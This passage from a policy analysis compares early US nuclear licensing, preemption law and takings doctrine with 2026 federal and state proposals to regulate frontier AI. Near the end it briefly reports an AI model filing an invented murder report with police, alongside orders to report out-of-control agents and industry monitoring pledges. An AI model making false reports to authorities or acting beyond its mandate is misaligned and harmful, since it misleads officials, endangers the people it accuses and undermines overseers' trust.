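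Trump also partly reversed the 1974 split. Another order, which he signed the same day as Executive Order 14300, made it possible for the Departments of Energy and Defense to authorize some reactors on federal land without direct NRC involvement. In October 2026 the NRC finalized a rule that lets companies use analysis and test data from the two departments' demonstration reactors when they apply for commercial licenses. The Energy Department, which inherited the AEC's promotional work, can therefore supply evidence for the NRC's safety decisions.

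FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports objections that the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight. The NRC replied that it would still review every application itself and apply the same standards. Reusing good test data could save time without weakening a review, but the NRC needs experienced staff to notice when the data do not fit a commercial plant. The White House wants to cut nearly 200 of the NRC's full-time jobs, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency was already losing its most experienced people.

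The NRC had until 23 November 2026 to finish rewriting its rules. It proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight only in September, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*.

### Should the Commerce Department license frontier AI?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the federal government, is part of the Commerce Department. The department exists largely to help American business grow. When the department gave the center that name in June 2025, it also told the center to help protect American technology from burdensome foreign regulation. CAISI therefore had its own promotional task, which it would keep if Congress made it a licensing body without changing its duties. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

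The best practical argument for keeping the roles together is again that expertise is scarce. CAISI already works with frontier developers, and a new agency would have to compete with them for the same few specialists. Commerce also administers export controls on advanced chips, so one department could oversee both AI models and one of their main inputs, as the AEC oversaw both reactors and enriched uranium.

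Commerce's export-control powers can reach the models too. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public use, which the Center for American Progress describes as a step toward "de facto licensing". Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the models were offline worldwide for 18 days. The episode shows that the government can stop a release, but a licensing system also needs rules that companies can read in advance. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that, as of October, the administration had not published its framework for reviewing models.

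CAISI is also weak. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned after a few months, and it has stopped publishing its research. It is unclear why it stopped publishing, but the AEC's attempt to hide its cooling tests shows why outsiders need to see such results.

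Officials have recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House could change or mute the center's findings to suit the industry, while others expect the new arrangement to bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. A White House official attributed a plan to move three senior CAISI officials there to coordination problems with Commerce, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The shift to the White House would not end the conflict between promoting and regulating AI, since the White House also wants American companies to dominate the field.

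Companies could influence a regulator in Commerce even without help from the department. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate every frontier model before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that CAISI could not block a model under this plan, and that a company could release one if CAISI missed its deadline. CAISI would also develop its tests with the companies whose models it measured. Khan thinks requiring public consultation would make it harder for companies to shape the rules in private. She also notes that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could run the assessments itself.

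A separate agency would not be fully neutral either. CEI's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach* objects that the government already funds, buys and regulates AI and uses it militarily. What has happened at the NRC since 2025 also shows that a president can push an independent commission toward promotion. Some people would prefer an industry body under government supervision, like the one that regulates American stockbrokers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested in July 2026 that the AI industry and the administration might agree on this model. Such a body would draw on the companies' expertise but depend on them even more.

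If Congress did choose Commerce, it could avoid some of the weaknesses of the AEC's 1961 reform by giving the licensing body its own research budget, so that nobody could divert safety money to promotional programs, and by requiring the body to publish its test results. Congress would find it harder to stop a commerce secretary from pressing the body to approve a model, even if the law gave the body's director the final decision. A separate agency would at least not face that pressure from the head of a department whose success depends on the industry's growth.

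## Whether states may set stricter safety rules than the federal government

A state that distrusts the federal regulator may want stricter safety rules of its own. Minnesota set such rules for a reactor in 1969, and California, New York and Illinois have recently passed safety laws for frontier AI developers. Supporters of state rules want a check on a federal government that may be too close to the industry. Opponents fear that fifty sets of rules would hold back a technology the whole country needs. For reactors, the courts settled on a compromise that lets a state refuse a nuclear plant because it would be a bad investment but not because it would be dangerous.

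### How preemption works

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can displace state law on the same matter, which lawyers call preemption. The U.S. Supreme Court described the main forms of preemption in 1983, when it ruled on a California nuclear law.

In express preemption, Congress states in a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Courts can find field preemption without such a statement if federal regulation is so thorough, or the national interest so strong, that they conclude Congress left the states no room to regulate. Conflict preemption is narrower. It voids a state law only if nobody could obey both the state and the federal rule, or if the state rule would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve.

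Suppose a federal agency lets a plant release 10 units of radioactivity a year and a state allows only 5. A plant that releases 4 units obeys both limits, but the state limit is still void if Congress has reserved all regulation of radiation safety for the federal government. A court could also strike down the state limit if it made plants so expensive that it defeated Congress's purpose.

### The 1959 amendment

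The 1954 Act did not expressly bar states from regulating reactor safety. Section 271 preserved their existing authority over the generation and sale of electricity. During the House debate, Representative Sidney Yates asked whether the AEC would have to decide if the public needed a proposed plant. Sterling Cole, the Joint Committee's chairman, answered that existing authorities regulated such matters and added, "We do not touch that in any respect."

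In 1957 the AEC proposed letting states set their own radiation standards alongside the federal ones, but it had dropped the idea by 1959. That year Congress added section 274 to the 1954 Act. It let a state take over the regulation of radioisotopes, uranium ore and amounts of special nuclear material too small to sustain a chain reaction, if its governor signed an agreement with the AEC. The state's program had to be compatible with the AEC's. The Joint Committee reasoned that radioisotopes posed a local and limited hazard, much like the X-ray machines and radium that states already regulated. Even for these materials, it did not want the AEC and a state to regulate at the same time.

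The AEC kept authority over the construction and operation of reactors. Section 274(k) stated that the amendment did not affect state power to regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". This implied that states had no power over radiation from reactors, but Congress did not say so directly.

The amendment's failure to exclude the states expressly was deliberate. A dissenting judge in the Eighth Circuit's *Northern States Power Company v. the State of Minnesota* (1971) quoted an exchange from the 1959 hearings. The Joint Committee's counsel asked whether the amendment should expressly exclude the states, and mentioned that Minnesota had already tried to license reactors. Robert Lowenstein, an AEC lawyer, replied that nobody could define the boundary between federal and state authority for every case, and that it was better to leave the details to the courts. Representative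 Carl Durham wanted a law clear enough to avoid litigation, but Minnesota was in court over the issue ten years later.

### Minnesota's limits on radioactive releases

Northern States Power was building a reactor at Monticello, on the Mississippi River, under a 1967 AEC permit. Minnesota's pollution agency granted it a waste permit in May 1969, but with much stricter limits on radioactive gases and liquids than the AEC's. The company sued that August. The judges agreed that the company could comply with both sets of limits, so the case depended on whether Congress had meant to exclude the states.

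The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the company by two votes to one. The majority relied mainly on the 1959 amendment, in which Congress recognized a state's authority over radiation hazards from certain materials for as long as an agreement with the AEC lasted. The majority reasoned that this would have been unnecessary if states already had that authority.

The majority also thought reactors needed uniform rules. A limit on releases affects a reactor's design and cost, so a state that set one would be regulating the whole plant. Congress had told the AEC to balance industrial progress against safety, and the majority feared that states "might conceivably be so overprotective" that they would hold back nuclear power.

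Judge Van Oosterhout, the dissenter, would have treated the federal limits as a minimum. He reasoned that Congress knew how to exclude the states in plain words and had chosen not to. He also objected that the trial court had refused to hear evidence on whether Minnesota's limits were reasonable, so the majority's fear of overprotective states was speculation. The AEC's 1971 proposal to cut permitted releases suggests that much stricter limits were feasible.

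The Supreme Court affirmed the result in the Minnesota case in 1972 without adopting the lower court's reasoning. The same year, another court struck down an Illinois law on reactor radiation and treated the Minnesota case as conclusive, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1972).

A later article, the Environmental Law Reporter's *Preemption Under the Atomic Energy Act*, points out that the Eighth Circuit could have decided the case on section 274(k) alone. The court also relied on section 274(c), which kept reactor construction and operation under the AEC. The test under section 274(k) depends on why the state made its rule, while the test under section 274(c) depends on what the rule regulates. This difference became important when California stopped approving new reactors but set no rules for how to build them.

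### California's moratorium

Used reactor fuel stays dangerously radioactive for thousands of years, and the United States had nowhere to put it permanently. Utilities stored it in pools designed for short-term use. In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated method of permanent disposal. Two utilities, Pacific Gas and Electric and Southern California Edison, sued in 1978.

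The Supreme Court upheld the moratorium in *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). All nine justices agreed on the result, which surprised many observers (Environmental Law Reporter, 1983). The Court concluded that since 1954 Congress had given the federal government control over radiation safety and left states to decide whether they needed more electricity, what kind of plant should produce it, where the plant could go and how much customers would pay.

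California said its reasons were economic. Without permanent disposal, storage pools could fill up and force reactors to shut down, or the cost of dealing with the waste could rise unpredictably. A committee of the state legislature had called the problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning". The moratorium also left the federal government to judge whether a disposal method was safe.

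The utilities argued that the moratorium contradicted the NRC's decision to keep licensing reactors. The Court replied that the NRC had found only that it was safe to proceed, and that an NRC license does not require anyone to build. It accepted that Congress wanted to promote nuclear power, but not "at all costs". In 1982 Congress had also passed up a chance to end the moratorium. The Senate approved language declaring that the country had met any legal requirement for an approved disposal method, but the House removed it to avoid preempting state law.

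The justices disagreed about whether a state could ban reactors on safety grounds. The majority said federal law would preempt such a ban, since Congress had reserved the whole field of nuclear safety for the federal government. It said a state could not regulate a reactor's construction or operation for economic reasons either. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, thought a state should be free to ban reactors even out of fear of a meltdown. In his view, the NRC's authority over how reactors were built left states free to decide whether to build them. Otherwise, a state choosing between coal and nuclear power would have to ignore the special dangers of nuclear power, and only the utility could weigh those dangers against the alternatives.

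### The difficulty of testing motive

Under the majority's approach, the same ban can be valid or void depending on the reason for it. California's legislature passed the moratorium as an alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot measure that voters rejected in June 1976. Proposition 15 would also have barred new reactors until there was a permanent method of waste disposal, but it would probably have been invalid under the Court's reasoning because it cited the threat of harm to California's land and people.

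Safety and cost are also hard to separate. A leak would endanger people and cost money, and unsafe storage might force a utility to close a reactor. A legislature that fears an accident can usually find an honest economic argument against the plant.

The Court declined to look for California's true motive. Legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, so a legislature may not have a single motive. The search would also have been pointless, because a state could stop reactors anyway by refusing each one on economic grounds. If states misused this power, Congress could take it away. However, the ruling gave states an incentive to describe their safety concerns as economic ones.

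Blackmun's test would be easier to apply, because a court can see whether a state has refused a plant or tried to change its design. It also fits the argument for uniformity better, because a manufacturer cannot easily build a different reactor for each state, but one state's refusal does not change the design of plants elsewhere.

### Where states gained more power

Congress later allowed stricter state rules in some areas. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977 let states set tighter limits than the NRC's on radioactive air emissions from nuclear plants. This partly reversed the Minnesota decision, since the state could now restrict Monticello's radioactive gases, but not its liquid releases. A 1980 law also let states impose certain siting and land-use requirements.

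States can also punish unsafe conduct after it has caused harm. Karen Silkwood was a laboratory analyst at a Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma that made plutonium fuel under a federal license. Over three days in November 1974, monitors found plutonium on her body and then throughout her apartment. She died in a car accident six days later, and her father sued under Oklahoma law for the contamination. The jury rejected Kerr-McGee's claim that she had taken the plutonium herself to embarrass the company, and awarded $505,000 for the harm and $10 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

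The company had complied with most federal rules. The federal investigation of Silkwood's contamination found only a record-keeping violation, although the company could not account for 0.522 percent of its plutonium over several years, above the permitted 0.5 percent. A federal appeals court threw out the punitive damages. It reasoned that an award meant to deter unsafe practices intruded on federal regulation as much as a state safety law would.

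In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that federal control of nuclear safety did not bar a punitive damages award under state law. The majority reasoned that when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, it assumed accident victims would sue under state law, even though it knew states could not regulate nuclear safety. The award was therefore barred only if it conflicted with federal law. The majority found no conflict, because Kerr-McGee could pay both a federal fine and state damages, and Congress had not meant to promote nuclear power by leaving victims without adequate remedies.

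The appeals court was right that the threat of a large damages award can change a company's behavior much as a rule does. But a jury judges one company after an injury, while a state regulation would set requirements for every plant in advance. The result is still strange, because Oklahoma could not have required Kerr-McGee to exceed federal standards, but a jury there could punish the company for recklessness even if it had met them.

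### Uniform rules or stricter states

The best argument for uniform rules rested on expertise and standard designs. The AEC already struggled to find qualified people, and state agencies would have had even fewer. Separate state reviews would have made standard designs harder to achieve and licensing more expensive. Uncertainty about state law was also costly because planning and building a reactor took 12 to 14 years. Pacific Gas and Electric spent at least $10 million on one project before notifying California that it intended to apply.

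Federal control did not guarantee uniform standards. Walker and Wellock write that the early AEC judged applications case by case because the technology was too new for general standards on every part of a reactor. Companies dealt with one safety regulator, but they could not always know in advance what it would require.

States also had a good argument, because their residents lived near the plants and the AEC was promoting the industry whose safety it judged. If the AEC set a limit too loosely, every state had to accept it. Had federal standards been only minimums, a state could have corrected such a mistake, and no state could have weakened protection. A state might have used impossible standards to ban reactors indirectly, but a court could have examined whether a particular limit was reasonable, as Van Oosterhout wanted.

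### State AI laws

Congress has not passed a frontier AI safety law, so states have acted first. California and New York enacted theirs in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026. All three require large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report safety incidents, but none requires a license. The table compares terms described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* and in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

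| State law | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Optional | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Optional | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Required | $3 million for repeat violations |

CSIS regards the states as useful places to test policy. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. More modest laws then passed, and members of Congress have drawn on them. This is some evidence against the fear that states will be overprotective, although more states could still pass laws that differ more sharply.

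The case for uniform rules is stronger for AI than for reactors in one respect. Minnesota's limits applied to a plant in Minnesota, but an AI developer usually offers the same model across the country, so one state's rules can affect users everywhere. The burden on developers looks manageable so far, because a company that met the shortest deadlines and hired an auditor could satisfy all three states on these points.

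### The dispute over preempting them

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. The order was meant to achieve the same result as the Eighth Circuit's Minnesota decision, which left states without reactor safety rules of their own. But the Eighth Circuit could rely on a detailed federal statute and an agency that had to license every reactor. Without an equivalent AI law, a court has much less basis for finding state rules preempted.

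In 2025, Congress considered a moratorium that would have restricted state AI regulation for ten years without putting federal safety rules in its place. The proposal had no close nuclear precedent. The Senate removed it from a budget bill that July by 99 votes to 1.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a narrower draft, the Great American AI Act. For three years it would have barred state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but states could still have regulated how companies offer and use them. The 1959 amendment similarly reserved an activity for the federal government and left other matters to the states. The draft's line between development and use could be just as hard to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a chatbot law might regulate both by requiring changes to how a developer trains or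 tests a model.

The draft led to the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. This is close to the Minnesota rule because it would exclude stricter state requirements even if a company could easily meet them, though the Act would exclude them expressly, unlike the nuclear law. The word "new" could cause litigation because it might seem to protect laws already in force, while the summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

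The July bill would preserve generally applicable state laws. These probably include the laws that allow ordinary injury suits, so someone harmed by a model could still seek damages, as Silkwood's father did. State attorneys general could also help enforce the federal rules. States gained a larger role in 1959, when Congress let them run their own programs for some nuclear materials.

Trahan had changed course by November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill described in her new summary, dated 19 November, would keep state laws that are more protective and preempt weaker ones "to create a federal floor". A week later there was still no bill text, and it was unclear whether Obernolte would support the change. Representative Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, was drafting his own bill with a federal minimum.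 He accepts some preemption but would reject a bill that stopped states from setting stricter rules.

A federal minimum would resemble the 1977 rule on radioactive air emissions and the approach Van Oosterhout favored for Minnesota. It would be harder to apply to AI. A regulator can compare two radiation limits by their numbers, but an AI law can be stricter than another in one respect and weaker in another. The June draft, for example, gave developers 15 days to report most incidents but 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger. A single 72-hour deadline would be stricter for most incidents and weaker for emergencies. Congress would have to say whether courts should compare whole laws or individual provisions, or leave that question to the courts, as it did with reactors in 1959.

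## Moving from private ownership to public control: how frontier AI starts from a different place

State and federal AI bills would restrict companies that already own the technology. In 1954, by contrast, the government held nearly everything a reactor needed and let companies have some of it under conditions. A government that wants to license or take over frontier AI today starts with far less.

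### Who held what in 1954 and 2026

| | Nuclear power, 1954 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Reactor data was secret, and the AEC decided who could see it | Developers keep their methods private, and the government relies on them for much of what it knows |
| Facilities | The government owned the enrichment plants and nearly all reactors | Companies own the data centers |
| Key material | The government owned all enriched uranium and plutonium | Companies own the chips and the model weights |
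| Staff | Most specialists worked for government laboratories or AEC contractors | Most specialists work for developers |
| Capital | The AEC had spent $155 million to $252 million on civilian reactors by June 1955, and companies had spent $4.9 million on early studies | Anthropic's annualized revenue approached $47 billion in May, and CAISI has $10 million a year |

The AEC had spent at least thirty times as much on civilian reactors as companies had spent on their first studies, but its total was at most about $3 billion in today's money. At its May 2026 rate, Anthropic alone took in more than that every month. It took in the annual budget of CAISI, the government body that tests frontier models, in less than two hours. CAISI is a small part of the government, which also has national laboratories and intelligence agencies.

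The contrast is weaker for people than for property. Union Carbide and General Electric ran government plants under contract, so many of the people who understood the technology already worked for private companies. Congress could change who owned a reactor without changing who employed them. A government that bought an AI company could also hire the company's managers to run it. But its engineers could resign and join a competitor, while reactor engineers before 1954 had no private reactor owner to join.

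### Conditions on permission and conditions on property

Before the 1954 Act, a company that wanted to own a power reactor needed Congress to change the law. If the bill had failed, the government monopoly would have continued. Congress could therefore attach conditions, and a company that rejected them could not own a reactor. Today, if Congress passes nothing, AI developers can keep training and releasing models. Supporters of licensing need a bill to pass the House and the Senate and usually to get the president's signature, and opponents can block it at any of these stages.

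The November 2026 elections improved the supporters' chances. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. In a September poll cited in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026), 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. But Trump has opposed measures that could hold the industry back. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, the Democrats would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

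Developers also try to shape the rules they would have to follow. In October Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published stronger proposals on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, they included government authority to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Companies lobbied over the 1954 Act too, but they were asking for access to a field the government monopolized, which Congress could refuse.

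The AEC had another advantage, because applicants had learned much of what they knew about reactors from its data. An AI regulator would have to get its information from the companies. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, said in October that officials would not just wait for companies to vouch for their own work. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that he suggested using outside auditors and letting officials check compliance themselves. Nat Purser, whose research institute wants audits for every frontier developer, told the Associated Press that models are becoming harder to oversee as they become more powerful.

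None of this makes it impossible to license an existing private industry. The 1954 Act took its licensing provisions from the Communications Act of 1934, which had replaced the Radio Act of 1927. Congress wrote the 1927 law for stations already on the air. Until then, the Commerce Department had little power to refuse a license. The 1927 law ended the existing licenses and required each station to give up any claim to its frequency before it could get a new license. Broadcasters kept their transmitters but needed permission to use them.

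The radio law is a closer precedent for licensing frontier AI than the 1954 Act. But broadcasters had a reason to cooperate because stations were interfering with each other's signals. AI developers have a similar reason only if each wants its rivals to slow down too.

### What the government took in 1946

In 1946 the government did take nuclear property from private owners. The 1946 Act required it to pay just compensation for the weapons patents the Act revoked and for fissionable material, including any that private researchers lawfully produced later. The AEC set the amount, and an owner who thought it too low could accept part of the money and sue for the rest.

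A board within the AEC heard patent claims. The law required the AEC to consider how useful and novel an invention was, and how much federally funded research had contributed to it. That last factor resembles Charles Jennings's argument that taxpayers have a claim on AI because they paid for decades of research. Federal contribution would be much harder to assess for a frontier model than for a single patent, because the model draws on thousands of public and private discoveries.

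The sums were small. In 1953 the government paid about $300,000, less than $4 million in today's money, for one of the most important early patents. It covered the use of slowed neutrons to make radioactive substances, a method Enrico Fermi and his colleagues had discovered in Rome.

The 1946 Act displaced hardly any private industry. The government had paid for the wartime plants and already owned them, and the contractors stayed on. No utility had to shut down a reactor or cut off its customers. The Act is good evidence that Congress can abolish private rights in a dangerous technology and compensate their owners, but Congress did so before the technology had a commercial market. A government that took over a frontier developer would acquire a business with investors, debts and customers around the world.

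### Compensation and free speech

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, usually measured by market value, when it takes private property for public use. In October, Anthropic was seeking a valuation near $2 trillion. Taking that company alone at that price would cost roughly a third of the federal government's annual revenue.

A president would need legal authority to order such a takeover. In 1952, during the Korean War, Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. Congress would probably have to authorize and fund the seizure of an AI company.

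Licensing costs the government much less, because a rule that restricts how owners use their property is usually not a taking. When deciding whether a rule is a taking, courts consider how much the owner loses, what the owner could reasonably have expected and what kind of action the government took. Even a ban might not require payment, because the Supreme Court said in 1992 that owners of commercial goods, unlike landowners, should expect that a new regulation might make their property worthless.

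Another Supreme Court case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), shows why conditions on a license are easier to defend than outright demands. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency secret test data to get permission to sell pesticides, and it objected when a new law let the agency use and disclose the data. The justices agreed that trade secrets are property, but held that a company has no claim if it submits data in return for permission to sell, knowing that the agency may disclose the data. The government might owe compensation only for data it had earlier promised to keep secret.

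An AI license could use the same reasoning to require test results or access to a model. But the Court limited that reasoning in 2015, when it ruled that the government could not make raisin growers hand over part of their crop as a condition of selling the rest. The Court said that selling raisins, unlike selling dangerous pesticides, is not a special benefit that the government grants. The government would argue that an AI model is more like the pesticides than the raisins, and a developer would argue the opposite.

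Developers could also argue that publishing a model is speech. Courts rarely let the government require approval before someone speaks. In 1999 a federal appeals panel accepted this argument for encryption source code and ruled that requiring a license to export it was unconstitutional. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the court reached a final decision. The argument may be weaker for a model's weights, because people can read source code and use it to exchange ideas, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way.

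The same problem arose in nuclear law in 1979, when the government used the secrecy provisions of the 1954 Act to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge temporarily blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether doing so was constitutional. A license based on a model's capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, would be easier to defend than one based on the text it produces.

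### Voluntary review and the threat behind it

The federal government has no licensing law for frontier AI, but it has begun to influence when and how companies release their models. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order on early access to models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, in which he rejected "overly burdensome regulation".

Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the order gave officials until 1 August to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer may ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and help choose those partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft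 had allowed 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14.

Officials set the threshold for a covered model through a classified assessment of its hacking abilities. Nothing in the section authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", according to a clause quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. So, on paper, a developer can refuse to take part and still release its model.

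Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models were suspended under export controls that same month, which makes the choice look less free. Other developers had no public rule for predicting what would lead to another suspension.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a law requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalize the administration's current approach. The June order and the suspension support a narrower conclusion. The order rules out required approval, and the government acted against Fable and Mythos after they had entered public use. The suspension also came before the framework's August deadline, so it cannot show how officials have treated releases since then. Developers have good reason not to release a model over the government's objections, because officials have shown that they can take one down. But that is a threat of later punishment,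 whereas a reactor owner in 1954 could not lawfully start without a license.

In September the administration added a second set of voluntary measures, in a one-page accord that six technology companies signed with Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as four layers of controls and audits. The companies would monitor their models during training and use, create internal teams to check that monitoring, hire independent auditors, and set up committees to oversee the work.

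The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, coordinates federal policy. Its first report is due within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. On 10 October the Force told companies to report out-of-control agents immediately or face consequences, according to *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* by the Turkish state broadcaster's TRT Haber. A few days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models had reported an invented murder to the Philadelphia police. The company had waited more than two months to tell law enforcement.

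Officials met the six companies again on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire external auditors and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They also promised "minimum internal standards" by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) adds that the committees should meet by that January date and assess whether the companies are keeping the agreement.

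These deadlines are promises, so a company that misses them does not break the law. The companies also choose and pay their own auditors. In the nuclear industry, the AEC made the licensing decision, and its outside advisers on the ACRS did not work for the applicant.

### The bills in Congress

Senators and representatives want to replace these promises with legal duties. The table compares five proposals as they stood in early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses.

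| Proposal | Permission required | Who tests models | Main federal power | What has to happen in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | Independent verification organizations | Refuse approval | Reintroduction |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | No license, but models must meet federal standards | Government evaluators inside companies | Block a release or limit growth in capabilities | First introduction, since it is a discussion draft |
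| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | No license and no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organizations | Block dangerous models | Reintroduction in revised form |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Approval before public deployment, after submission of a development plan | A new federal department | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development | Reintroduction |
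| National AI Charter Act (Jayapal) | A company charter, and approval before a high-risk system's release | Government facilities | Refuse a charter or order a shutdown | First introduction, since it is a framework |

Senator Adam Schiff announced his MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would make developers wait for government approval before releasing a model, while the SAFE AI and FRONTIER proposals would let them go ahead unless the government stopped them. This difference would matter most when officials were short of time or staff. Slow reviews would delay releases under Schiff's bill, but might let a dangerous model through under the other two.

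The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of these three. Under the July version, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development or use by emergency order if it presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill text, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Three Mile Island accident might not have qualified, because its cleanup cost about $1 billion and nobody proved in court that the radiation had injured them.

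The SAFE AI draft would go further inside the companies, with government evaluators testing models before internal use as well as before release. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, because CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models that harmed other people. One sponsor, Celeste Maloy, is a Republican. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the federal rules as a minimum that states could exceed. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the power to stop a model in an emergency would begin almost immediately.

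The bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar comes closest to recreating the position of 1946. Advanced development would have to stop until a new federal agency was running and had written its rules. Companies would then have to ask permission to continue, as they did for reactors in 1954. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes two stages, a plan before development and final approval before public deployment, much like the construction permit and operating license for reactors.

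Superintelligence itself would remain illegal. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare the maximum 20-year prison sentence to existing penalties for unlawful work on nuclear weapons. Their definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that can easily be modified to do so. A regulator would have to decide how broad that range must be, and a strict regulator might apply the ban to models already in use. Sanders plans to revive the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

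Representative Pramila Jayapal would have the government license AI companies as well as their products. Congress would have to approve any AI company worth at least $1 billion, and a new authority would approve smaller ones. Each company's charter would need approval again every ten years, which would give the government regular chances to change the terms. A commercial reactor license under the 1954 Act could last forty years.

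Her proposal would also interfere most with existing property. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, so some of the largest developers might have to sell part of their business. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, supports the plan and points out that nuclear operators have long had to meet public terms. But they accepted those terms before they owned any reactors. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear who would have to sell what.

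Other lawmakers want the government to be able to stop a model without a full licensing system. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for AI companies and federal authority to block unsafe models. Their draft would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

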